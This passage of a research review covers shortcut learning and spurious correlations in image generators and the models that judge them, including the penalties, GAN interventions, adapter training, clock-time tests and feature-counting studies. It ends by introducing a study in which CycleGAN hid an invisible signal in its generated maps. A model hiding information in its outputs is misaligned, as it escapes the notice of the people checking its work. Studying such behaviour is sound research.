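The penalty is zero when the prediction for both labels together equals the combination of the separate predictions. Training minimises the usual denoising loss plus the penalty weighted by λ. When images have more than two attributes, the program picks two at random for each training example.

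The duck example shows how this could help with a missing pair. Suppose the training data contains no ducks on land, but does contain the other three combinations of bird and setting. If the penalty is zero for all of them, the separate predictions for "duck" and "land" combine to

s(duck, land) = s(duck, water) + s(hen, land) − s(hen, water)

To generate a duck on land, the model starts from a duck on water and adds whatever distinguishes a hen on land from a hen on water. Reweighting cannot supply a combination that is missing from the training data. Gaudi and colleagues applied the same calculation to four clusters of points at the corners of a square, with one corner missing from the training data. The plain formula put points between two of the known corners, while the version with the penalty put them at the missing corner.

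The table below gives the scores on coloured digits for models trained with the penalty.

| Measure | Uniform coverage | Non-uniform coverage | Partial coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity, both labels together | 100 | 99.98 | 68.82 |
| Conformity, labels combined separately | 99.99 | 99.95 | 52.38 |
| Divergence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.17 |

The penalty removed nearly all of the failures caused by non-uniform coverage and about half of those caused by missing pairs. (The 68.82 comes from a model with λ = 0.5, and the other figures for partial coverage from one with λ = 1.) Results varied widely around the average of 52.38. Some unseen pairs came out right more than 90 percent of the time, others almost never, and certain colours failed with many digits. Colour variety for a 4 with no colour specified rose from 1.71 to 2.63 bits, still below the 3.0 bits of the training data. If λ is too large,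 the model satisfies the penalty by ignoring its labels.

Training a separate model for each attribute did not solve the problem. With partial coverage, this older approach reached 10.85 percent when the researchers combined the two models' predictions. A model trained only on digit labels still learns from images that show each digit in its usual colours, so it learns those colours as part of the digit.

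The results for photographs of faces were weaker. Gaudi and colleagues removed every smiling man from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, trained models on the rest, and then asked the models for smiling men. The penalty raised conformity from 2.51 to 8.63 percent with both labels together, but lowered it from 10.55 to 8.79 percent with labels combined separately. Separate models for each attribute did better, at 24.20 percent. The images with the penalty looked more like real photographs of smiling men according to FID, which fell from 95.41 to 43.76 for labels combined separately. But the judge misclassified smiles in about 8 percent of photographs, so its errors could account for much of a conformity score this low.

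A more revealing test varied the strength of the smile in requests for a man. Everyone who smiled in the training data was a woman. As the researchers increased the strength, the people in the plain model's example images gained long hair and make-up along with a broader smile. In the examples from the model with the penalty, the smile grew but the features associated with gender stayed much the same. This intervention on the request suggests that the plain model had tied the smile to the appearance of women. However, the evidence for the added features comes from selected examples, with no count of how often they appeared.

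The penalty also requires every attribute to be labelled in advance, and adding a new value means training again. It is appropriate only for attributes that can vary independently, such as digit and colour. A penalty that made "duck" and "swimming" independent might distort how a swimming duck looks.

### Blond hair and gender in GANs

Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention*, studied GANs that generate images from a class label. In the CelebA photographs, only 5.72 percent of the people labelled "blond" are men. They trained BigGAN on these photographs with blond hair as the label, and used a judge model to estimate how many of the generated blond people were men. Switching the label from "not blond" to "blond" also shifts the gender of the generated faces, so a user might conclude that hair colour affects gender.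 They call this problem "spurious causality".

The researchers repeated the experiment on Waterbirds and on a simpler version of coloured MNIST, in which each digit was red or green and was labelled only as 0–4 or 5–9. They planted a correlation by giving 80 percent of the images with each label the usual colour for that label. The table gives the percentage of images with the rarer feature.

| Label | Rarer feature | Training data | Judge's estimate for training data | Plain GAN | After the remedy |
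|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | Men | 5.72 | 5.85 | 3.97 | 6.13 |
| Blond | Eyeglasses | 1.66 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 1.90 |
| Blond | No lipstick | 18.78 | 17.61 | 11.04 | 16.34 |
| Digit group | Rarer colour | 20.00 | 20.00 | 0.16 | 23.50 |
| Waterbird | Land | 5.03 | 8.72 | 5.52 | 6.75 |
| Landbird | Water | 5.00 | 8.96 | 4.69 | 4.89 |

The result is clearest for the coloured digits, where the judge identified every colour correctly. The rarer colour appeared in one training image in five but in only about one generated image in 600, so the GAN had made a moderate correlation almost absolute. For blond hair, the GAN also exaggerated the correlations for all three features, but by less.

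The Waterbirds figures are harder to interpret. The judge classified 5.52 percent of the GAN's waterbirds as being on land, close to the true proportion of 5.03 percent in the training data. But it classified 8.72 percent of waterbirds in the training photographs as being on land, because it mistook some water backgrounds for land. According to its published accuracy, it made this mistake for 5.26 percent of waterbirds on water. If it had the same error rate on generated images, nearly all of the GAN's apparent 5.52 percent would be mistakes, and the true share would be about 0.3 percent. The GAN may therefore have matched its training data, or it may have almost never generated waterbirds on land.

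These figures measure how often a cue appears for a given label. The GAN accepted only one label, so users could not specify a blond man. Nam and colleagues also did not report whether generated digits with unusual colours still belonged to the right group. Their results show that the GANs exaggerated the correlations, but not whether they had shortcuts.

Nam and colleagues' remedy has two steps, the first of which changes the generator's training. They trained an ordinary classifier to recognise blond hair from the same photographs and found that it tended to be less certain about generated blond men. A classification error at the 20th percentile among blond men, fairly low for that group, was at about the 70th percentile among all blond people. Smiling, which has no clear correlation with blond hair in CelebA, showed no such pattern. They therefore added a small term to the generator's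 loss that rewards images the classifier gets wrong, which encourages rare combinations without requiring labels for them.

This extra term can distort the overall distribution of images, so the second step discards some images after generation. A GAN's discriminator, the network that distinguishes real images from generated ones, outputs a probability D that an image is real. In the ideal case, D / (1 − D) equals how common such an image is in the real data divided by how common it is among the generated images. The program keeps each image with a probability proportional to that ratio. The new loss alone raised the share of men among blond people from 3.97 to 6.02 percent, discarding alone raised it to 5.02 percent, and both together raised it to 6.13 percent.

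In another experiment, researchers used 4,000 photographs with gender labels to aim for an even split between men and women. They gave rare combinations more weight in training, then discarded generated images until the proportions were right. Both steps together produced 47.11 percent men, close to the judge's estimate of 47.15 percent for a reference set that was exactly half male. Discarding alone reached 38.49 percent. Discarding doesn't change the generator, so the original GAN could already draw blond men but rarely did. The method is wasteful, because if only 4 in every 100 generated images show men, about 92 have to be discarded to reach an even split.

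### New combinations from fully correlated data

Partial coverage left the coloured digits with two possible colours each. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) used an even stronger correlation by selecting training images in which each feature completely determined the others. In one dataset of simple shapes, for example, the shape determined the colour, size and orientation. They did the same with two sets of face photographs, using ethnicity, gender and age in one and skin tone and face shape in the other. The diffusion models had about 9 million parameters and received no labels.

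Some of the generated images nevertheless showed new combinations, such as hearts in a colour that no heart had in the training data. For the simple shapes, the researchers trained a nearly perfect judge on all possible combinations and used it to count the new ones as training went on. They describe three stages:

- In the *burn-in* stage, new combinations are frequent, but the images don't yet look like the training data.
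- In the *originative* stage, the images look right and some still show new combinations.
- In the *exact* stage, the model reproduces its training data almost perfectly and new combinations become rare.

The best time to stop training depends on the data. The models chosen to produce useful new combinations were trained for 100 passes through the data for the shapes, and for 800 and 1,200 passes for the two sets of faces.

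The diffusion model trained on coloured digits mostly failed to draw unseen pairs, but that experiment measured a different ability. Scimeca and colleagues counted new combinations that appeared without being requested, whereas Gaudi and colleagues asked for a particular pair and checked whether they got it. A model could occasionally produce a green heart and still be unable to draw one on request. The coloured-digit model also got a third of its unseen pairs right, so new combinations occurred in both studies. Gaudi and colleagues write that such successes happen "by accident rather than design".

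The three stages support that reading to some extent. New combinations were most common before the model had learned the data well, and they became rare as its fit improved. Some may be errors by a model that has learned what hearts and colours look like but not yet which ones belong together. Scimeca and colleagues are more optimistic and hold that diffusion models can go beyond the surface statistics of their training data. Counting new combinations does not show which explanation is right. The stages imply that the result of a shortcut test may depend on how long the model has trained, and the scores for coloured digits come from training runs of a fixed length.

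Generators without labels cannot have shortcuts; Scimeca and colleagues wanted to prevent shortcuts in classifiers. They trained groups of 100 classifiers on the correlated images and rewarded them for disagreeing about 3,000 generated ones. Every classifier for the shapes relied on colour without this reward, but up to 11 percent relied mainly on another feature when it was added. The generated images were varied enough to reduce classifiers' reliance on a shortcut a little, but this result does not show whether a generator would follow a prompt.

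### Giving an adapter the cue by another route

The experiments so far used correlations that researchers chose or measured in a dataset, but a training task can also create one. Companies that let users put themselves into generated pictures often use an *adapter*, a small network that feeds information from a reference photograph into a large generator whose weights stay fixed. Developers usually give the adapter a photograph and train it to make the generator reproduce that photograph. The person's identity is the intended concept, but the pose, facial expression and lighting in the reference also match the target perfectly, so an adapter that copies everything gets a lower loss than one that extracts only the identity.

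*Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts* (Goyal, Qian and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the reference photograph shows a smiling person and the prompt asks for a snarling one. A conventionally trained adapter reproduced the smile instead. Because the prompt changes the person's expression but not their identity, this failure is direct evidence that the adapter transfers expression along with identity.

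Their solution is to supply the cues by another route during training. They used ControlNet, an add-on that steers a generator with a map of, for example, the position of the head and the features of the face. In simplified notation, ordinary training minimises the difference between the photograph X and the output

G(A(X))

where A is the adapter and G the generator. The new method uses

G(A(X), S(C))

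where C is the pose and expression in the photograph and S is the ControlNet, whose weights are also fixed. The generator now receives the pose and expression anyway, so the adapter gains little by encoding them. After training, the researchers remove the ControlNet, and the prompt can determine the pose and expression again.

They also tested a variant for cases where the adapter's training photographs differ in style from the generator's usual output. They trained a LoRA, a small set of changes to a model's weights, on the same photographs before training the adapter, and removed it afterwards.

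The experiments used FLUX.1-dev, a large publicly released text-to-image model, and an internal collection of a few million photographs of people. For each prompt, Goyal and colleagues compared the personalised picture with the one the generator makes without the adapter. If the adapter adds only identity, the two should show similar poses and expressions. The table gives results for adapters that receive a cropped face.

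| Training method | Similarity of identity (higher is better) | Similarity of expression (higher is better) | Difference in head pose (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.715 | 0.347 | 16.1° |
| With the style LoRA | 0.671 | 0.458 | 13.3° |
| With ControlNet | 0.712 | 0.580 | 12.7° |

With ControlNet, the expression followed the prompt much more closely, and identity was preserved almost as well. Adapters that receive the whole body also improved: the average distance between corresponding body points fell from 167 to 138 pixels. Each comparison used the same adapter and photographs and changed only the additional route during training, so the results support the explanation that adapters copy pose and expression because the training task rewards copying.

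The row for the style LoRA complicates that explanation. The LoRA supplied no information about the pose in each photograph, yet it reduced the difference in head pose almost as much as ControlNet did. Part of ControlNet's improvement in pose must therefore come from something other than pose information, perhaps from disturbing the generator less in general. The evidence that ControlNet has a specific effect is stronger for expression, where its improvement was about twice the LoRA's.

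The correlation also partly remained. A difference of 12.7 degrees is still considerable, although Goyal and colleagues don't report how much two pictures from the same prompt would differ without leakage from the reference. They tested one fairly simple type of adapter and note that better ones might give better results. As with the independence penalty, developers must know the cue in advance, and they also need a module that can supply it.

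### From toy data to large models

The diffusion models for coloured digits had 8.2 million parameters and generated images of 28 by 28 pixels. Their labels were complete, and each attribute had its own input. A text-to-image model receives a sentence instead, and its text encoder may mix information about, for example, a bird and a pond before it reaches the image network. Experiments with separate labels cannot detect a shortcut that arises in the text encoder.

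It is also unclear which kind of coverage a large model's training data has. Gaudi and colleagues suspect that the best current models have learned from data with non-uniform or partial coverage, and so may fail at arbitrary combinations. But these two conditions gave very different results in the most relevant test, which used coloured digits. Conformity with both labels together was 99.98 percent with non-uniform coverage, where rare pairs occurred, and 33.14 percent with partial coverage, where they were missing. Hundreds of millions of captioned pictures surely include ducks on land, but may not include a more unusual combination. The digit results can't be applied to either case without knowing what the training data contained.

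A small experiment in the same study shows that earlier training can matter. Gaudi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on CelebA, again without smiling men, and asked for "a smiling male celebrity". Without the penalty, conformity was 56.57 percent, compared with 2.51 percent for the model they had trained from scratch. Stable Diffusion had presumably seen many smiling men before the fine-tuning, so removing them from CelebA did not make the combination new to it. The two models also differed in size and in how they received the request, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap is due to earlier training.

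The penalty raised that score only slightly, to 58.57 percent. When the researchers instead combined separate prompts for "smiling" and "male", the penalty raised the score from 14.19 to 49.15 percent. Most people write a single prompt, so the penalty would have improved their results in this test by about two percentage points.

Planted correlations are also simpler than natural ones. A digit's colour can change without affecting its shape, but a duck on land stands differently from one on water, shows its feet and casts a different shadow. If a large model draws such a duck badly, the cause could be a shortcut or just a lack of examples of standing ducks. Researchers also know which cue to look for in a planted experiment, but have to guess in a released model. A model that passes a test for reliance on water may still rely on another cue, such as reeds.

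## Testing released models by their outputs

Researchers can't plant a correlation in a model someone else has trained and released, but they can prompt it and examine the pictures. One way is to ask for a combination that breaks a common pairing, such as a butterfly in a beehive, and check whether the usual companion appears anyway. The other is to give the model captions from real photographs and compare how often each feature appears in the real and generated pictures, though this doesn't separate the cue from the concept as the first method does.

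### Prompts that break a habitual pairing

*Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* defines concept A as *contextually contradicting* concept B if the model associates A with a third concept, C, that B rules out. For example, children can cry at Disneyland, but a model that associates Disneyland with happiness may struggle to draw children crying there. The prompt "A butterfly is in a bee's hive" often produced a butterfly on a flower. Here the butterfly is the intended concept and the flower is the cue.

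The researchers used three sets of prompts. Whoops! is an existing set of 500. Its creators described two things that usually go together, then replaced one with something less compatible. Many of these prompts are easy for recent models, so the researchers picked 100 difficult ones and called them Whoops-Hard. For the third set, ContraBench, ChatGPT generated candidates and human annotators kept 40 that clearly contained a contradiction, including "A cow grazing on a city rooftop" and "A fireplace burning inside an igloo".

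The researchers generated three images per prompt with FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. GPT-4o, a vision-language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text, rated how well each image matched its prompt from 1 to 5. They multiplied the average rating by 20, so the lowest possible score is 20. The table also includes a remedy that changes the prompt during denoising.

| Model | Whoops! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
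|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 78.85 | 44.30 | 57.16 |
| FLUX.1-dev with changing prompts | 85.10 | 62.13 | 66.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.63 | 55.73 | 57.50 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with changing prompts | 85.87 | 64.40 | 65.33 |

On a separate set of simple prompts without contradictions, FLUX.1-dev scored 93.46 with the same judge. Its 57.16 on ContraBench corresponds to an average rating just below 3. GPT-4o was instructed to give a 3 to pictures that show the main subjects but lack important attributes or actions. Scores on Whoops-Hard are low partly because the researchers chose those prompts for their difficulty.

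A low score doesn't always indicate a shortcut. A model might fail "A crab with four claws" because it can't count, or "A cake wishes a happy 202nd birthday" because it can't produce legible writing. Even for the butterfly prompt, the rating doesn't record what went wrong. A butterfly on a flower and a butterfly beside a shapeless brown lump might both receive a 2, but only the first would suggest that the model associates butterflies with flowers. The conformity score for coloured digits had the same weakness. A control would also help. If the model can draw a bee inside a hive but not a butterfly inside one, the problem isn't drawing the hive.

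The researchers also noticed that a cue can be a style. FLUX.1-dev produces realistic pictures by default, but it often drew fantastical subjects, such as a kangaroo delivering mail on a bicycle, as cartoons, even when the prompt asked for a photorealistic image. They show selected examples and don't count how often this happened.

### Changing the prompt during denoising

A diffusion model settles the layout of a picture in its first denoising steps, then the shapes, and finally the details. With the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", a night sky and a moon appeared in the earliest steps, and later steps could not turn night into day. When the early steps used a prompt with a dog and a bird instead, and later steps used the original prompt, the scene stayed in daylight while the dog became a wolf and the bird became a bat.

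The remedy, called Stage-Aware Prompting, automates this trick. A language model checks the prompt for a contradiction, writes up to three prompts to use in turn, and sets when to switch between them. For a dragon blowing water, the program begins with "A dragon blowing white smoke" and changes to "A dragon blowing water" at step 3 of 50. The substitute has to resemble the final object in shape and position. When the researchers replaced the bat with a rat, which doesn't fly, they got a sitting wolf with bat wings.

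The method raised FLUX.1-dev's score on Whoops-Hard by about 18 points and its score on ContraBench by 9. On simple prompts, the score barely changed, going from 93.46 to 93.06. GPT-4o both wrote the substitute prompts and rated the pictures, which could have favoured the method. However, 61 people who compared pairs of pictures without knowing GPT-4o's ratings judged the method's pictures closer to the prompt than FLUX.1-dev's in 81 percent of comparisons, and closer than Stable Diffusion 3's in 70 percent.

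These results are better evidence of the cause than the original scores, because the model's weights stay the same and only the prompts change. If the model draws a wolf at midday after starting with a dog, it could already draw that combination. The wolf example also shows a night sky becoming established before the animal is recognisable, a possibility assumed in the duck calculation in the section on theory.

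Substitutes can also help by giving the model a familiar pose to work from, as when the program starts with a gymnast for "A professional boxer does a split". An improvement there could mean that the model had a poor representation of a boxer doing a split, rather than that the word "boxer" brought a cue with it. The method also left many failures. The researchers attributed 63.3 percent of those they analysed to poor substitutes, 33.3 percent to things the model couldn't draw in any case, such as an empty swimming pool, and 3.3 percent to bad timing.

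### Clocks at ten past ten

Watch advertisements nearly always set the hands to ten past ten, so that position is a plausible cue for the words "watch" and "clock". It is also convenient to test, because the angles of the two hands show whether the model followed the prompt. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) tested 52 image models on 7 October 2026 using Magnific, a platform that offers models from many companies. Each picture was supposed to contain three identical clocks.

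When the prompt named no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67 percent of the images. Any time would have fitted that prompt, so 10:10 was a default, not an error. Cazzaniga then asked 20 current models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The prompt gave these times in digits, described the position of each hand in words, or combined that description with an attached drawing of three dials. An answer counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of its target and the hour hand within 0.6 hours.

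| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 | Individual clocks at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% | 74% |
| Time in digits | 34% | 21% | 25% |
| Hand positions in words | 30% | 18% | 22% |
| Words and a drawing | 75% | 2% | 5% |

Two of the models don't accept a drawing, so the last row covers only 18 models. Naming a time usually moved the hands away from ten past ten, but often to the wrong place. When the prompt gave the time in digits, 309 of the 540 clocks were wrong. Only 136 of those showed 10:10, so more than half of the errors need a different explanation.

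Eleven of the 20 current models produced no fully correct image from digits on Magnific. The following selection includes both successes and failures.

| Model | Clocks at 10:10 when no time requested (of 27) | Correct images, digits (of 9) | Correct images, drawing (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 | 7 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 9 |
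| Flux.3 Image | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Krea 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 |

Seedream 5 Pro behaves like Model A in the duck example. It almost always draws 10:10 when the prompt gives no time, but it drew every requested time correctly when the prompt used digits. When the prompt described the hands in words, six of its nine images were fully correct. A study that only counted clocks at 10:10 would have ranked it among the worst models. In 2026, MAI Image 2.5, Flux.2 Max and Flux.2 Pro still drew every clock at 10:10, whether the prompt gave the time in digits or in words.

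A model can fail to draw a requested time without having a habit of drawing 10:10. Ideogram 4.5 produced no correct image from digits on either platform, yet it rarely drew 10:10 when no time was requested. On the second platform, Higgsfield, only 2 of 54 such clocks showed 10:10. A strong preference for that time can hardly explain the failures. The model's main problem seems to be that it can't translate a written time into hand positions.

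In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about older models by retraining one of them. They first prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 for clocks showing each of the 48 quarter-hour times. Fewer than 1 percent of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the correct position. The average error was about 90 degrees, the same as for randomly placed hands.

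They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,406 images of clocks in which ten past ten was less common than the average time. With ordinary text prompts, accuracy stayed between 0.2 and 0.7 percent, which suggests that the model's earlier failure was not due only to training photographs that favoured 10:10. When the researchers replaced the written time with vectors computed from the angles of the hands, accuracy rose to between 63 and 78 percent, depending on who or what read the clocks. The model could learn to draw any time, but text was a poor way to specify which one.

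The same team found similar behaviour with fractions of round objects, such as three quarters of a pizza. The four models came within 0.10 of the requested fraction about 20 percent of the time, and the correlation between requested and generated fractions was close to zero. A model that always drew half a pizza would score about the same, but these four tended to draw whole objects or conventional slices.

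Tests like these can rule out a suspected shortcut in a particular case. If a model sets the hands to whatever time the prompt names, then the prompt controls the hands, at least for the times and scenes in the test. Output tests can also establish that a habit overrides an explicit request. The evidence is strongest for MAI Image 2.5, since it got every image right with the drawing and can therefore draw other times. (The drawing also made some models' dials flatter and plainer, which may have made them easier to draw or read.)

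The images alone don't show at what stage the requested time was lost. In a pilot, Seedream 4 printed 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in the date windows of three watches while all their hands pointed to 10:10, so the text had evidently reached the image. In other cases, the text encoder might be at fault, or the platform might have rewritten the prompt. Cazzaniga did not examine training photographs and treats their influence as a hypothesis. Each model also produced only nine images per kind of request on Magnific. However, the 12 models available on Higgsfield gave similar results there, with 54 percent of images fully correct when the time was given in digits, compared with 52 percent on Magnific.

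### Counting features in real and generated pictures

Tests with unusual prompts require somebody to guess the cue in advance. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, instead compared thousands of features at once. They took 10,000 captioned photographs from LAION-5B, a public collection of web pictures, and generated counterparts to each photograph from its caption using four older models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky.

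The researchers then ran both pictures through DINOv2, a separate network, trained on unlabelled photographs, that describes a picture as a list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrote those numbers as a few active features out of a dictionary of 32,000. To find out what a feature represented, for example palm trees, the researchers looked at the pictures that activated it most strongly. They used a type of SAE whose dictionary entries are all weighted averages of real data, because ordinary SAEs can learn quite different dictionaries from one training run to the next.

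For each feature k, the comparison uses the score

δ(k) = σ( mean of ξ_k over generated images − mean of ξ_k over real images )

where ξ_k is the strength of the feature in a picture, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that the averages are equal. Bohacek and colleagues call a feature *suppressed* below 0.1 and *exaggerated* above 0.9, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.2 in average strength. (The paper also rewrites δ as a ratio of probabilities, but that version has the opposite sign if a higher energy means a lower probability, as it does in the paper's definitions.)

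The score depends on the difference between the two averages rather than their ratio, so it is less sensitive to changes in rare features. Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 whenever it is active. If it appears in 60 percent of the real pictures and 30 percent of the generated ones, the averages are 6 and 3, and δ is about 0.05. If it appears in 2 percent of the real pictures and none of the generated ones, δ is 0.45, close to the value for a perfect match. Bohacek and colleagues nevertheless report that rare features deviated more than common ones. Under this formula, that is possible only if the rare features were very strong where they appeared, or if the averages left out pictures without them.

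All four models generated some features much too often and others much too rarely, with a longer tail on the rare side. The overly rare features included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and the overly common ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. The two versions of Stable Diffusion deviated in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.82 between their scores. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had correlations of only 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky. Kandinsky was the only model that tended to leave out pans.

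The SAE in this study is applied to finished images. Its 32,000 features represent patterns in DINOv2's activations, and they would be the same if a human had painted the images. An active palm-tree feature shows that an image contains something DINOv2 represents as a palm tree, but it doesn't show how Stable Diffusion came to draw one. SAEs trained on a generator's own activations are better suited to studying that.

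More importantly for shortcuts, δ measures one feature at a time, not which features occur together. Of the 1,000 invented photographs of ducks and hens, 450 show ducks on water and 50 show hens on water. If a model given plain captions put all 500 ducks on water and all 500 hens on land, it would exaggerate the correlation as far as possible. But 500 of the 1,000 pictures would still show water, so δ for water would be exactly 0.5 if the water looked the same in all of them. A researcher would have to compare the frequency of water separately for ducks and hens to find the change. The study's web tool lists which features occur together and could suggest pairs to check in this way.

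A small difference between an individual picture and its photograph can also be misleading. Bohacek and colleagues found repeated templates, such as the same outline of a garment, among the closest matches, and the models had apparently memorised them. Some of the largest mismatches had vague or inaccurate captions, so the model was unlikely to draw what was in the photograph.

### Differences that come from the captions

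Using the original captions as prompts at least avoids a problem Seshadri and colleagues found with occupations, where much of the apparent exaggeration came from differences between prompts and training captions. For engineers, the share of women was 10 percent both in the generated images and in training images whose captions, like the prompts, didn't name a gender.

Small changes in wording can matter just as much. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. After the researchers matched captions to prompts as closely as they could, the remaining exaggeration averaged 1.11 percentage points for prompts that began "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for those that began "A portrait photo of". Any single measure of how much a model exaggerates a stereotype therefore depends on the choice of prompts.

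Some exaggeration remained even when the prompts were training captions. It averaged 2.05 points for captions that didn't name a gender, so Stable Diffusion may have amplified the imbalance slightly. The exaggeration could also have come from the later stages of training, since, as Seshadri and colleagues note, Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained for longer on a subset of more attractive pictures. This also complicates the comparison by Bohacek and colleagues. If that subset contained few scanned documents, a model that reproduced it faithfully would draw less white space than LAION-5B as a whole contains.

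### Shortcuts in the judge models

Most of these studies rely on judge models, which can have shortcuts of their own. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested for such shortcuts by building a set of questions about pictures in which a cue suggests the wrong answer. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the question is about the weather. They tested vision-language models that answer questions, not image generators.

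Yang and colleagues started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions, of which GPT-4o answered 11,225 incorrectly. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious correlation might explain, and human annotators accepted 194 of them. For each one, the researchers used Stable Diffusion to make ten pictures with the spurious cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 patterns in which the cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 percentage points.

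This procedure tests the judges by intervention, but the generator may have shortcuts of its own. If Stable Diffusion drew rain whenever it drew an umbrella, a model that answered "rainy" would be right. Human annotators therefore checked that the generated pictures matched their descriptions.

The researchers tested 15 vision-language models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them. Random guessing would give 40.7 percent on all three kinds of question.

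| Model | Original pictures with a cue | Generated pictures with a cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.32 | 47.02 | 82.74 |
| o3 | 29.03 | 50.00 | 85.48 |
| o4-mini | 33.06 | 51.45 | 82.02 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.42 | 37.42 | 78.79 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.90 | 42.58 | 73.06 |

All 15 models did worse than chance on the original pictures. GPT-4o's score of 15.32 percent was bound to be low, because the set consists of questions it had already answered incorrectly. The results for models that played no part in the selection are more informative. The accuracy of o3, for example, fell from 85.48 percent on ordinary questions to 50 percent on generated pictures with a cue. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cues, because the ordinary questions were different and may have been easier. Some of the 124 patterns, such as mistaking a mannequin for a real person,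 are closer to plain confusion than to shortcuts.

GPT-4o also judged the pictures for the contradictory prompts, so a shortcut of its own, such as associating umbrellas with rain, could have led it to rate correct pictures low. How often this happened is unknown, because rating a picture against a prompt is a different task from answering a multiple-choice question.

Better instructions help a judge somewhat. When Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering, its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.13 to 41.94 percent, which is still about chance. Fine-tuning helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B more, raising its accuracy from 35.20 to 78.40 percent on patterns it had not seen during fine-tuning, but its overall performance fell by about 14 percent.

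Newer automatic judges can still differ widely on something as simple as the time a clock shows. Güzelant and colleagues tested three of them on the same 960 clock images from their own method, all set to times other than quarter hours. GPT-5.6 marked 50.7 percent as showing the requested time, Claude Opus 5 marked 46.7 percent, and a smaller network built specifically to read clocks marked 77.6 percent. Human readers found 75.3 percent correct in a different sample from the same method, which used quarter-hour times, so the two general-purpose models probably misread many correct clocks.

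Cazzaniga's two main readers, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, classified 96 percent of the clocks in the main study the same way. They could still have made the same mistakes, and nobody has yet checked a sample of the clocks they agreed on. Such mistakes probably don't explain the large differences between image models, since some got every image right and others none, but the small differences are less certain.

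A judge may even respond to something that no human can see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. JPEG compression, resizing and the camera all leave faint traces in a picture's pixels, and these traces can correlate with the picture's subject. In LAION, for instance, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land.

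The researchers planted such a link in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by assigning one of 22 JPEG settings to each class and recompressing the training pictures. They varied the strength of the link by changing how many pictures received their class's setting. The stronger the link, the more easily a small classifier could predict the JPEG setting from the encoder's output, and the more the setting interfered with recognising the subject. With a strong link, the encoder became worse at classifying the original test pictures but did well on ones with the same planted link. It also became better at detecting resizing and the make of camera, although the researchers had planted no link to either.

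Encoders trained on labels or captions, including CLIP, were more sensitive to these traces than DINOv2. DINOv2 is trained on pictures with altered colours, blurring or no colour at all, and the researchers found that these changes made another encoder less sensitive. DINOv2 still detects some traces, which could have affected the 32,000-feature comparison. The real photographs in that comparison came from all over the web and had been compressed and resized in many different ways, while each set of generated pictures came from a single model. A feature could therefore differ between the real and generated sets because of how the files were made rather than what they show. Neither study tested whether this affected any of the features.

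Generators may also reproduce these traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained encoders on pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated for the ImageNet classes, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG setting. They expected no traces of varied processing in these pictures, but the encoders became about as sensitive to compression and resizing as an encoder trained on real photographs. This suggests that Stable Diffusion had reproduced such traces along with the subjects they accompanied.

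## Three cases in which the pictures alone mislead

Stojnić and colleagues found that invisible traces of compression can interfere with how a network recognises a picture. In 2017, another team had found a generator that added invisible traces of its own and relied on them, while its pictures looked normal. A 2018 study of medical scans showed that a generated scan can look convincing but misrepresent the patient. A 2024 study using coloured circles showed that a model that draws the wrong picture may already be able to draw the right one. Later work has confirmed some of the conclusions of these last three studies and limited others.

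### A hidden signal in CycleGAN's maps

CycleGAN is a GAN for image-to-image translation, which turns one kind of picture into another, such as an aerial photograph into a street map. It learns from a pile of photographs and a pile of maps, without needing to know which map belongs to which photograph. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.)

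The model contains two generators. F turns photographs into maps, and G turns maps into photographs. Two discriminators push the results to look like real maps and real photographs. That alone would not tie a map to its photograph, because F could draw a realistic map of some other town. Training therefore also minimises the *cycle-consistency loss*:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

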